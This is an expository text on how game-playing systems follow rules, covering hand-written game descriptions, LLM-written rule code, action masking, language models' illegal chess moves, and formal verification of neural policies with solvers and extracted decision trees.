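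The top row is relatively easy because, when changes are permanent, the shortest win needs at most about as many steps as there are facts. Any step that changes nothing can be left out. A program can then check a proposed win by playing it through. If changes can be reversed, a win may have to pass through exponentially many positions.

Even finding the legal moves in one position can take exponential time if the number of variables is unlimited. GDL guarantees that every case has an answer, but a program may not be able to find it in time.

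### A sound game that nobody meant

Suppose an author forgets one diagonal when writing the rules of tic-tac-toe, so that three marks from the top right to the bottom left do not count as a line. The game is still playable, it always ends, and either player can win. Exactly one player has the turn, and each cell has exactly one value. Even the statement that exposed the Othello fault holds, because it uses the faulty rules' definition of a completed line. A separate statement about the missing diagonal would expose the error, but an author who forgot the diagonal in the rules would probably not think to write one.

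To find this fault, one must compare the description with something outside it. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (Kowalski and Szykuła, 2020) recommends two automatic tests. The first, perft, counts all legal sequences of moves up to a fixed depth. The second plays many random games and records averages, such as the players' payoffs and the length of a game. For chess, anyone can compare the perft counts with published values.

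A count of move sequences must reach six moves to reveal the missing diagonal. For sequences of one to five moves, the correct and faulty rules give the same counts of 9, 72, 504, 3,024 and 15,120. At six moves, the correct rules give 54,720 and the faulty ones 55,440. The difference comes from 180 five-move games that X should have won on the missing diagonal. Under the faulty rules, these games continue with four possible next moves each, which adds 720 sequences. If the rules instead gave the winner's points to the loser, the counts would agree at every depth, but average payoffs would show the mistake.

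Testing against other people's versions reveals a fault only if those versions don't share it. Kowalski and Szykuła report in a footnote that they had recently found "a subtle bug" in every existing GDL version of Amazons, a board game in which each move also blocks a square. Researchers had commonly used these versions in experiments. The footnote mentions a corrected version but does not describe the bug or how they found it. The people who wrote the versions may have copied the bug from one another, or several may have made the same mistake. In either case, agreement among the versions was not evidence that they were right. Kowalski and Szykuła also write that errors occur in every general game playing system and sometimes go unnoticed for years.

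The right rules are not always clear, either. Of 14 games that had the same names in Ludii and Regular Boardgames, only five had fully equivalent rules. Many of the differences came from simplifications or from variants with the same name. The paper that compared them proposes counting two descriptions as the same game if their game trees are isomorphic, meaning that their positions and moves match one to one. Thielscher's tic-tac-toe, which stores only the marked cells and begins with a single fact, would then be the same game as the version above, which begins with ten. Isomorphic trees always have equal move counts, but equal counts do not prove that trees are isomorphic.

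### When a language model writes the rules

A language model can now write the rule encoding as a program, called a code world model, that computes a game's legal moves, state changes and results. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have the model write this program before play begins. During play, a conventional search uses the program to choose moves, much as a general game player does with GDL, so the language model need not simulate the rules or choose moves itself.

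Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a first version of the game's rules in Python from a description in ordinary language and five sample games between players who move at random. Software then turns each step of the sample games into unit tests. Given the recorded position and move, the program must reproduce the next position, what the players observe, the rewards and the legal actions without crashing. When a test fails, the language model receives the error report and revises the code.

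Lehrach and colleagues get most of their results with a method that keeps several versions and chooses which to revise next. It favours versions that pass many tests and versions that have had few revisions, so it can back out of a dead end. It stops when a version passes every test or when it has used all its allotted calls to the language model.

They tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that the games could not have been in the language model's training data. Five of the ten were games of perfect information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess. For all five, they report correct programs with high accuracy on new positions.

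The other five involve hidden information. For these, the sample games included the hidden cards and moves, although the players could not see them during actual play. Lehrach and colleagues tested the finished programs on 10,000 fresh steps from 100 games, in which each player either moved at random or used a search based on the true rules:

| Game | Unit tests passed | Fresh tests passed | Calls to the language model |
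| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 500 |

For gin rummy, the paper's text gives 84% for the unit tests and 79% for the fresh ones, but its table gives the lower figures above. The program is badly wrong by either set of figures. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring is the cause, because it has several stages and many special cases, and the language model had to work it out with only a few examples.

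The gin rummy program failed its unit tests, so anyone could see that it was faulty. The programs for Bargaining and Hand of war are more troubling in this respect, because they passed every unit test and still got nearly 2% of the fresh tests wrong. The scores combine several kinds of prediction, so they don't show how many of the errors concerned legal moves.

Results were worse when the sample games contained only what one player could see. The tests could not compare hidden positions directly, so the language model also wrote a function to guess the hidden course of play, and the tests checked whether the program, run on that guess, reproduced what the player saw and did. In Bargaining, the code passed all of these tests on the sample games but only 67% on new ones. Passing them is also weaker evidence that the rules are correct, since different rules can produce the same observations.

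Lehrach and colleagues also had the resulting players compete against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. When the sample games included the hidden information, the players that used written code did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of war. The gin rummy player did so despite its faulty program, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time. Winning matches is therefore poor evidence that a player has the right rules.

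The paper lists verifiability as an advantage of this approach, because a search can avoid illegal moves by choosing only from the program's list. It notes that this is "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". If the code lists an illegal move as legal, the search can choose it with no sign of an error.

### Why a sample is weaker than a proof

For a small game, a test can cover every case. Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 boards and two possibilities for whose turn it is, which makes 39,366 cases, so a program can compare two rule sets on all of them. Agreement in every case would prove that they permit the same moves. For chess, a tester has to choose a sample of positions, which is likely to miss rules that rarely apply.

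Suppose a rule affects one step in a thousand and five sample games contain 200 steps in total. If the steps were independent, there would be about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that none of them involved the rule. The written description might mention the rule, but the unit tests would usually not reveal a mistake in the language model's encoding of it. A test on 10,000 steps would almost certainly catch the mistake, but the program would still score about 99.9%. An average over steps weights each rule by how often it applies, even though a rare rule may decide the game.

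The score also depends on where the positions come from. With the same rules and code, the gin rummy program scored 74.6% on the fresh test games but 90.4% on steps from its matches against Gemini. Gemini's forfeits may have ended many of those matches before the difficult scoring stage.

Errors in the code can matter more when a player searches for good moves. If the code wrongly counts some move as a win, random players will choose it only occasionally, but a searching player will choose it whenever it can, because it looks like the best move available. This leads the player to positions where the code is wrong, so a low error rate in random games is weak evidence that errors will be rare in its games.

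Many general game players take the same risk when they infer a game's properties. Haufe and colleagues note that successful programs check a property such as "a cell never holds two pieces" by looking for violations in random matches. If they find none, they treat the property as true without proving it. Relying on a false property can make a player discard an easy win from its search, and avoiding such mistakes was one reason for developing automated proofs.

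Yet a test can catch faults that a proof misses. The tic-tac-toe rules with the missing diagonal satisfy all the general statements above, so proving those statements would not reveal the fault. A few dozen random games played under the correct rules would almost certainly include one that ended on that diagonal, and the faulty rules would fail to end it. A proof covers all positions but only the properties that somebody thought to state, while a unit test covers only one position and one move but compares the whole next position with the right answer.

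Someone also has to supply the right answers for the tests. Lehrach and colleagues could take theirs from OpenSpiel, a library of working game programs, so each unit test compared the new code with an existing implementation. When a language model turns a company's written policy into rules for an agent's tools, there is usually no such implementation, so a person who knows what the policy means has to decide the right answer for each test case.

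## What is lost when play is learned instead of derived from the rules?

Many learned game players never make an illegal move, because a separate program works out the legal moves for them. The neural network only ranks the moves, and an action mask removes the illegal ones before the agent chooses. If π(a | s) is the policy's probability for action a in state s, and L(s) is the set of permitted actions, the masked policy is

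π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ_{b ∈ L(s)} π(b | s) if a is in L(s), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a policy gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first move is illegal. Masking removes the first move and rescales the other two to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The agent now plays only legal moves, but its play no longer shows how much probability the policy gave the illegal one. Policies that gave the three moves 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008, or 0, 0.6 and 0.4, would also end up with 0.6 and 0.4 after masking. These three policies can't be distinguished from any number of masked games, only from their probabilities before masking. The amount that the mask removes, 0.5 in the first case, is the probability that the policy would break a rule in that state without the mask.

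The network gives each action a numerical score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual way to exclude invalid actions, which is to replace their scores with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. This works only if at least one action is legal. If a fault in the rules leaves a player with no legal move, every action gets the same score, and the softmax makes all the forbidden actions equally likely.

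### Where AlphaZero and MuZero use the rules

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, relies on the rules throughout. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) explains how such programs work. For each position, a network estimates a probability for every action and a value for the position, and both guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The softmax that produces the probabilities covers only the legal moves, which has the same effect as masking the illegal ones. A program that encodes the rules computes every position the search examines and runs the self-play games from which the network learns.

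Soemers and colleagues connected this kind of learner to Ludii, so that it could train on any of Ludii's 500 or so games without new code for each. The main difficulty was that the network has a fixed number of outputs, and each action that could ever be legal in a game should have its own. A program can infer the full list of actions from a GDL description, but for Ludii games it may only be able to approximate the list, so two different legal moves may share an output. The player would still make only legal moves, but its network could not score those two moves differently.

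*Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing* (Maras, Kępa and colleagues, 2024) describes a player whose network does not output action probabilities. The network only estimates how good a position is, and the Regular Boardgames system supplies the moves. In tests against a search without a network, with 600 simulations per move on each side, one version of the network won 88% of its games of Reversi but only 10% of its games of Hex on a 9×9 board. The player lost games when its network learned poorly, but it could not break a rule, because the network had no part in generating the moves.

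MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, instead learns its own model of how a game proceeds and searches with it. Because this model is not derived from the rules, the moves in an imagined line of play are not guaranteed to be legal, nor the imagined positions to be correct. Soemers and colleagues point out that MuZero still needs a real simulator outside the search to generate the games it trains on. The actual game can also supply the legal moves for the current position. Masking out all other moves there is enough to keep the executed move legal, though errors deeper in the search can still make it a bad one.

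### What agents do when the mask is gone

Huang and Ontañón tested directly whether agents that train with a mask learn the rule behind it. Their agent played µRTS, a small strategy game, and received a reward of 1 each time a worker harvested a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to base. Each action includes the map cell of the unit that should act. The agent usually had only two units, a base and a worker, so on a 24×24 map only 2 of the 576 cells were valid choices. The mask restricted the agent to valid units and attack targets, but the agent could still get other details of an action wrong.

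Huang and Ontañón then evaluated agents that had trained with the mask but had to act without it. The table gives averages per episode, each of which lasted at most 200 steps:

| Map | Reward with mask | Reward after removal | Choices of an invalid unit after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

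With the mask removed, more than four in five of the agent's choices on the 16×16 map were invalid. The agents had learned something about which units were theirs, since about a quarter of their choices on the largest map were valid, compared with about one in 288 for random choices. But nobody could have predicted how often they would fail without the mask by watching them play with it on.

The training method explains why the agents learned so little about the rule. Suppose four actions have equal probabilities, and the agent chooses the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four actions' scores in proportion to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is invalid and the mask is on, the values are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The invalid action's score then changes only as a side effect, when training adjusts weights that several scores share.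 Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the masked policy, which chooses the actions during training. The update does not directly optimize the unmasked policy.

They also tried penalties for invalid actions in place of a mask. With a penalty of 0.01 on the 4×4 map, the agent earned the full reward of 40 and almost never chose an invalid unit, so it had learned both the task and the rule. On the larger maps, most of the agents with penalties also stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training, but none averaged a reward above 1, which means they hardly harvested anything. Agents trained with the mask solved the task at every map size, but their policies depend on the mask.

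A language model can still write an illegal move when its prompt lists the legal ones, because the list, unlike a mask, doesn't restrict its output. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play over 800 games of chess against one another and against simple programs. Most of the models were given the legal moves, because they could not play effectively without them. Several still made illegal moves at elevated rates, and the paper singles out rates above 5% as a concern. A few models did worse than a player that picks legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move. Some of those failures were formatting errors rather than chess errors.

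### Can a language model work out the legal moves from the rules?

A language model can also receive the rules themselves and try to apply them. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested this with 35 GDL games and four models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained the full game description and asked for the answer without any explanation. An exact GDL interpreter supplied the correct answers. The models had four tasks:

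- predict the next state from a state and the players' moves
- list all the legal moves in a state
- predict the state after several given moves from the start of the game
- choose several legal moves from the start and predict the resulting state.

Świechowski and colleagues scored each answer with the Jaccard index and with a stricter score that counts only answers that are exactly right. The Jaccard index is the number of items that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model listed six of the seven legal moves in the earlier tic-tac-toe position and nothing else, its Jaccard index would be 6/7, or about 0.86, but its answer would be wrong under the strict score. The strict score matters more for a permitted set, because a checker that uses the six-move list would reject a legal move.

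The table gives the average share of exact answers over all 35 games, with five moves in the last two tasks:

| Model | Next state | Legal moves | State after given moves | Own moves and resulting state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

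These averages do not represent GDL games in general, because Świechowski and colleagues chose many games that were especially easy, especially hard or likely to separate the models. They also hide large differences between games. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the legal moves perfectly in every test position for 23 games, but in fewer than half the positions for six others, including Othello and a version of Reversi. In chess it gave the exact set in only 15% of positions, and the other three models never did. Its chess lists were still mostly right, with a Jaccard index of 0.78. The ranking of the models also varied between games. In Othello, GPT-OSS gave the exact set 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%.

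In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state correctly in 85% of cases but did much worse at listing the legal moves. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that this is because a state forms one coherent whole, while each legal move is a separate item to discover. The gap probably also has a simpler cause. To apply a given move, a model needs only the rules that concern that move, but to list the legal moves it has to consider every candidate and rule out those that leave the king in check.

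Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors built up over several steps. It predicted the exact state in 86.3% of cases after one move from the start and in 73.4% after five. The number of steps does not affect the accuracy of GDL interpreters.

Changing the names in the rules makes no difference to an interpreter either, but it made the models less accurate. Świechowski and colleagues replaced every name that was not a keyword, such as `cell`, and repeated the five-move prediction task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exact answers fell from 73.4% to 58.3% with numbered terms (`term12`), 52.3% with unrelated words (`openvessel`) and 64.3% with random strings (`AoinIj6`), though the last drop was not statistically significant. The researchers call the overall loss mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS fell from 38.9% to 1.4% with unrelated words. Misleading names seem to do more harm than meaningless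 ones, which suggests that the models rely on the usual meanings of words as well as on the rules.

One of the games, `farmers`, shows how a model can replace the given rules with more sensible ones. The game's description lacks two rules, so when a player buys or grows one kind of goods, the player's other goods disappear. The game's author presumably forgot that in GDL nothing carries over to the next state without a rule for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when Świechowski and colleagues asked whether the description contained mistakes. But when asked to predict states, the Gemini models silently behaved as if the missing rules were there.

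Those predictions may well match what the game's author meant, but they are wrong about what the description implies. This is a serious drawback for someone looking for faults in a rule encoding, because predictions that silently correct a fault also hide it. An interpreter would have made the goods disappear, and a tester could have noticed.

A similar error occurred in small versions of checkers. Their initial states include facts about the white squares that no rule preserves, so those facts should disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them. This probably explains why, in the smallest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state perfectly when given the current one but never correctly predicted the state one to five moves from the start.

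### Illegal moves in chess

In chess, a language model may have met millions of games in training, and a tester can ask it for a move without supplying any rules. The first section gave some results of this kind from Pleiss and colleagues. Their full set includes a middle category of positions, which they reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side and which do not appear in a large database of master games. The percentages below are the shares of proposed moves that were illegal:

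| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and a destination square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's figure for scattered pieces is also inflated because, in 200 of those 500 positions, it wrote out its reasoning against instructions and ran into a length limit. Among its remaining answers, 54.3% were illegal. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and developers have since released stronger models, so the table doesn't show the best that language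 models can now do.

Reasoning made the largest difference but used many tokens (words or pieces of words). At the moderate setting, GPT-5 used about 3,400 per well-known position and about 17,000 per scattered one.

Most of the illegal moves in scattered positions involved the rule that a player in check must get out of it. Random placement often leaves the king attacked, so the player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions but in only 0.4% of the well-known ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and in 0.9% of those without. A model can therefore break this rule fairly often and still look almost flawless on well-known openings. Check does not explain all the illegal moves, because GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in positions without a check still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with scattered pieces.

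### Does legal play show that a model has learned the rules?

Researchers have looked for the rules inside smaller models trained only on records of games. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained one such model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves that never showed the board. They then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read the position of every piece from the network's internal activity. Their paper and several later studies argued that the model keeps track of the board and that this internal board influences its choice of moves. If so, the model learned something like the state and rules of Othello without being given them.

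A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a learned program keeps track of the board. In Connect Four, for example, a column stays open until it holds six discs. A program that picks columns at random without looking at the board makes only legal moves for the first six turns, and illegal moves stay rare for a while afterwards, so it would score well on a test of early positions.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore designed tests around whole sequences, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about formal languages. Applied to a game, the theorem treats two histories as leading to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A model that has learned the game should then accept the same continuations after two different routes to the same board, and it should distinguish boards that permit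 different continuations. The models they examined, which covered games, logic puzzles and navigation, did well on earlier tests, but the new tests showed that the models' representations of these domains were much less coherent than those results suggested. Vafa and colleagues also found that such models can fail when used for a slightly different task.

A later analysis of Othello-GPT found that its internal representation of the game was fragmented, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025) concluded that models trained on move sequences can form internal representations of the board.

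Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ask a narrower question, close to the claim about the unaided policy. They call a model sound if it chooses a move in L(h) after every legal history h that leaves at least one legal move, so one counterexample refutes soundness. Unlike the method of Vafa and colleagues, theirs needs no probability threshold to decide which continuations a model accepts.

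Twenty-four small chess models, trained using six collections of games and four training methods, each played Black against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent looked up the probabilities of the model's possible replies to each legal move, then played the move that made any single illegal reply most probable.

None of the 24 models was sound. For the model trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games, the failure rate depended heavily on how the opponent chose its moves. When the opponent played the moves the model rated most likely, 17.2% of attempts produced an illegal reply. This rose to 67.3% with random legal moves and 97.2% with the targeted opponent. An ordinary trial in which the model plays both sides could give the 17.2% figure, which would make the model look far more reliable than it is.

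Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether an internal board guides the model's moves. If it does, an opponent should be able to provoke illegal moves by steering the game into positions that the probe misreads. For all 12 models trained on random games, this opponent was less successful than one that moved at random. They conclude that in most of their models the board that the probe reads has no causal role in the choice of the next move. A readable board inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it to follow the rules. This result does not refute the earlier findings about Othello-GPT, which is a different model of a simpler game.

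### What the explicit rules supplied

A GDL reasoner returns the exact set of legal moves, but a model that learns from games has no comparable source for that set. Balogh and Jelasity cite a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967, which implies that no method can learn every such set of rules exactly from legal examples alone, even among those that define fairly simple languages. In chess, for example, a move that never occurs in the training games may be illegal, or it may be legal but so bad that nobody plays it. The same theory allows for models that make only legal moves but omit some. Such a model could play legally, but anyone using it to judge another player's moves would wrongly reject the legal moves it omits. Even with the complete rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the full set of legal moves in only 15% of chess positions.

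The reasoner also returns a derivation, which a second program can check. Pleiss and colleagues asked their models for a short rationale with each move, but a rationale is more text from the same model, and it can sound convincing even when the move is illegal. The experiments with probes show that a checker can't simply read the reason from the network either. With a mask, there is still a derivation of whether a move is legal, but none of why the player preferred it.

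Learned play is also harder to update when the rules change. Suppose the organisers of a tic-tac-toe tournament forbid X to open in the centre. They add a condition to one rule, and a general game player follows it from the next game on. A player with a mask follows it just as quickly, but its network still evaluates positions as if the old rules applied. If the new rule introduced a kind of move for which the network had no output, someone would have to change the network too. A chess model without a mask contains no rule that anyone could edit, so it would need further training, and only tests could show whether it had learned the change. A language model can read the new rule in its prompt, but the `farmers` example shows that it may follow the more familiar version instead.

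A GDL rule applies to a rare position exactly as it does to a common one. A learned player is less reliable in rare positions, and more training data helps mostly in positions that are easy to reach. Balogh and Jelasity trained next-move models on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. An opponent that moved at random provoked illegal replies in 95.4%, 85.4% and 67.3% of attempts respectively. An opponent that looked for the model's mistakes provoked them in 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2%.

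## Can a learned policy be proved to obey the rules?

A proof must show that the unaided policy chooses an action in L(s) in every state s that the agent can reach. For tic-tac-toe, a program can do this by checking each position separately. Play can reach 5,478 positions, of which 4,520 are unfinished. The program gives each unfinished position to the policy and checks that the chosen move is legal, which takes seconds in total. At a billion positions per second, the same procedure would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years for the 10⁴³ chess positions that Shannon estimated. Proofs about larger systems therefore have to cover many states at once.

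### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A neural network is a long formula. In a common design, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). A verifier writes out the network's equations and the negation of the rule, and a solver searches for numbers that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a state in which the policy breaks the rule. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the policy obeys the rule for every input the equations cover.

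Suppose the can-collecting robot measures its charge as a number x between 0 and 1, and its owner forbids searching at 0.5 or below. A network with two hidden neurons makes the decision:

```
h1 = max(0, x − 0.4)
h2 = max(0, 0.1 − x)
y  = h1 + 2·h2 − 0.1
```

The robot searches if y > 0. A counterexample must satisfy these equations with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and y > 0. Each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero), which gives four cases, and within each case the equations are linear:

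- If both are off, y = −0.1, so the robot does not search.
- If only h1 is on, y = x − 0.5, which is positive only above 0.5, where searching is permitted.
- Both cannot be on, since x would have to be above 0.4 and below 0.1.
- If only h2 is on, y = 0.1 − 2x, which is positive whenever x is below 0.05.

The last case contains a counterexample, because the robot goes searching when its charge is 0.02. A tester who never let the battery get that low would miss it. If further training changed the weight 2 to 1, y would be −x in the last case and never positive. The four cases together would then prove that the robot obeys the rule.

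With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method is slow in the worst case. Their solver delays splitting into cases by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a neuron's input and output. It adjusts values to repair the mismatch, and splits on a neuron only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

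Katz and colleagues tested the solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five networks of 300 ReLU neurons each could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

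Two of the rules forbid "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks these rules apply to obey them, taking an average of about 11 minutes per network for the first rule and 5 for the second. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

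Thirty-five networks violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They sometimes did so because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the written rule was at fault.

### What solvers can handle now

Solvers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the one property for which Reluplex had reached no result at all. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds. Some of the gain probably comes from better hardware. The table gives the winner's results on a few of the competition's problem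 sets:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

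The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The solver proved every property of the largest network but left more than a third of the vision-transformer problems unresolved, although those networks are nearly 2,000 times smaller. The type of network and the size of the input region that the property covers both affect the difficulty.

True-or-false inputs, like the facts in a GDL state, can also go into the equations. The problems in one synthetic set have between 2 and 100 such inputs each, and four solvers settled all 100 problems. Tic-tac-toe's 29 possible facts would fit in that range, but the usual encoding of chess has 768 inputs, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The legal moves would also have to go into the equations.

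Eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, and one unfinished tool gave 955. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A claimed proof is not easy to check, and the organisers count it as correct unless another solver finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted any of them, but ACT was wrong ten times on other problem sets, so those proofs deserve some doubt. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require solvers to output proofs that other software can check.

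The running program also differs from the equations because a computer rounds, while the equations use exact real numbers. The same network may choose different actions on different hardware when an input is close to the boundary between two actions. Reluplex also rounds internally, and Katz and colleagues say its soundness is therefore not guaranteed.

A proof of this kind needs no environment model because it concerns single decisions. It shows that the network does not choose a given action for any input in a given region. It assumes the input is accurate, and it does not show that following the network's advice avoids a collision. It also covers inputs that no flight would produce, so a counterexample may be a situation that never arises.

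### Rules about images and text

For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. If the input were a camera image, the rule would need a formula that is true of exactly the pixel arrays that show an aircraft ahead. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, which is why networks are trained to recognise aircraft.

The competition's image problems mostly avoid this because the task is to determine whether small changes to one given picture can change the network's answer. For VGG-16, the changes affect anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A proof that the network is stable around that picture doesn't cover a new picture of the same object.

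Another approach puts a second network, an image generator, in front of the policy. In one problem set, the policy steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images. The generator produces each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other conditions, so a property can refer to the position directly. Nine solvers settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

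Text is harder still, because it is not obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. One of the sentence classifiers in the table recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. To set the problem, researchers generated paraphrases of each question and used a language model to convert each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around each question's paraphrases, and the classifier must give the right answer everywhere in that box. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and most points inside it probably correspond to no sentence. A proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

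### Checking the policy together with its environment

"The battery never runs flat" concerns what happens after the robot acts, so proving it takes an environment model. In an MDP, fixing the policy leaves no choices open, and what remains is a Markov chain, a model with only states and probabilities for the next state:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

A model checker can then compute the probability that the policy ever reaches a bad state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* defines a policy as safe if this probability is within a limit.

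In the earlier example of the robot with two charge levels, a search on a high charge drains the battery to low half the time, and a search on a low charge empties it one time in ten. Suppose training produced a policy that always searches on high, but on low searches with a probability of 2% and otherwise recharges. This policy breaks the owner's rule, and we can use the chain to calculate the risk. Starting from a high charge, the battery has about a 6.5% probability of running flat within 100 steps. If the robot never stops working, the battery will eventually run flat with probability 1.

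All these figures depend on the model. If the robot's battery is worn and empties in one low-charge search out of five, the same policy has about a 12.5% probability of emptying it within 100 steps. A proof that the risk stays below 10% would still be correct for the model, but the 10% limit would not hold for this robot.

Checking takes more time and memory as the number of reachable states grows, since the checker has to run the policy on each one and store the result. The robot has two working states and tic-tac-toe has a few thousand, so both take almost no time. At 100 bytes per state, a chain with a billion states would take up 100 gigabytes. A policy that depends on the whole history, as a language model's does on its conversation, can make the chain infinite. In a game, the checker also needs either a model of how the opponent plays or a way to cover every legal reply.

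### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. Each path through the tree is a short list of inequalities, which makes a tree much easier to verify than a network. But trees are hard to train by reward. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore train a network first and have a tree imitate it. They call the method VIPER.

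VIPER lets the current tree play, records which action the network would have chosen in each state that comes up, and trains a new tree on everything recorded so far. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. States where a mistake is costly get more weight. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward that the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. In the video game Pong, the weight is low while the ball is far away and high when it is about to pass the paddle. For a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an older imitation method that ignores these differences needed 7,967.

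Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree never loses in a simplified version of Pong, where the ball bounces off three walls and the player guards the fourth side. They could not prove this for Atari's Pong because they had no model of how that game responds to actions. The simplified game's state consists of five numbers, for the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

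The tree for this game had 31 nodes and played 50 test games perfectly. The solver still found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. Either adding a node at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault, and the solver then proved that the controller never loses. Each solver run took under five seconds.

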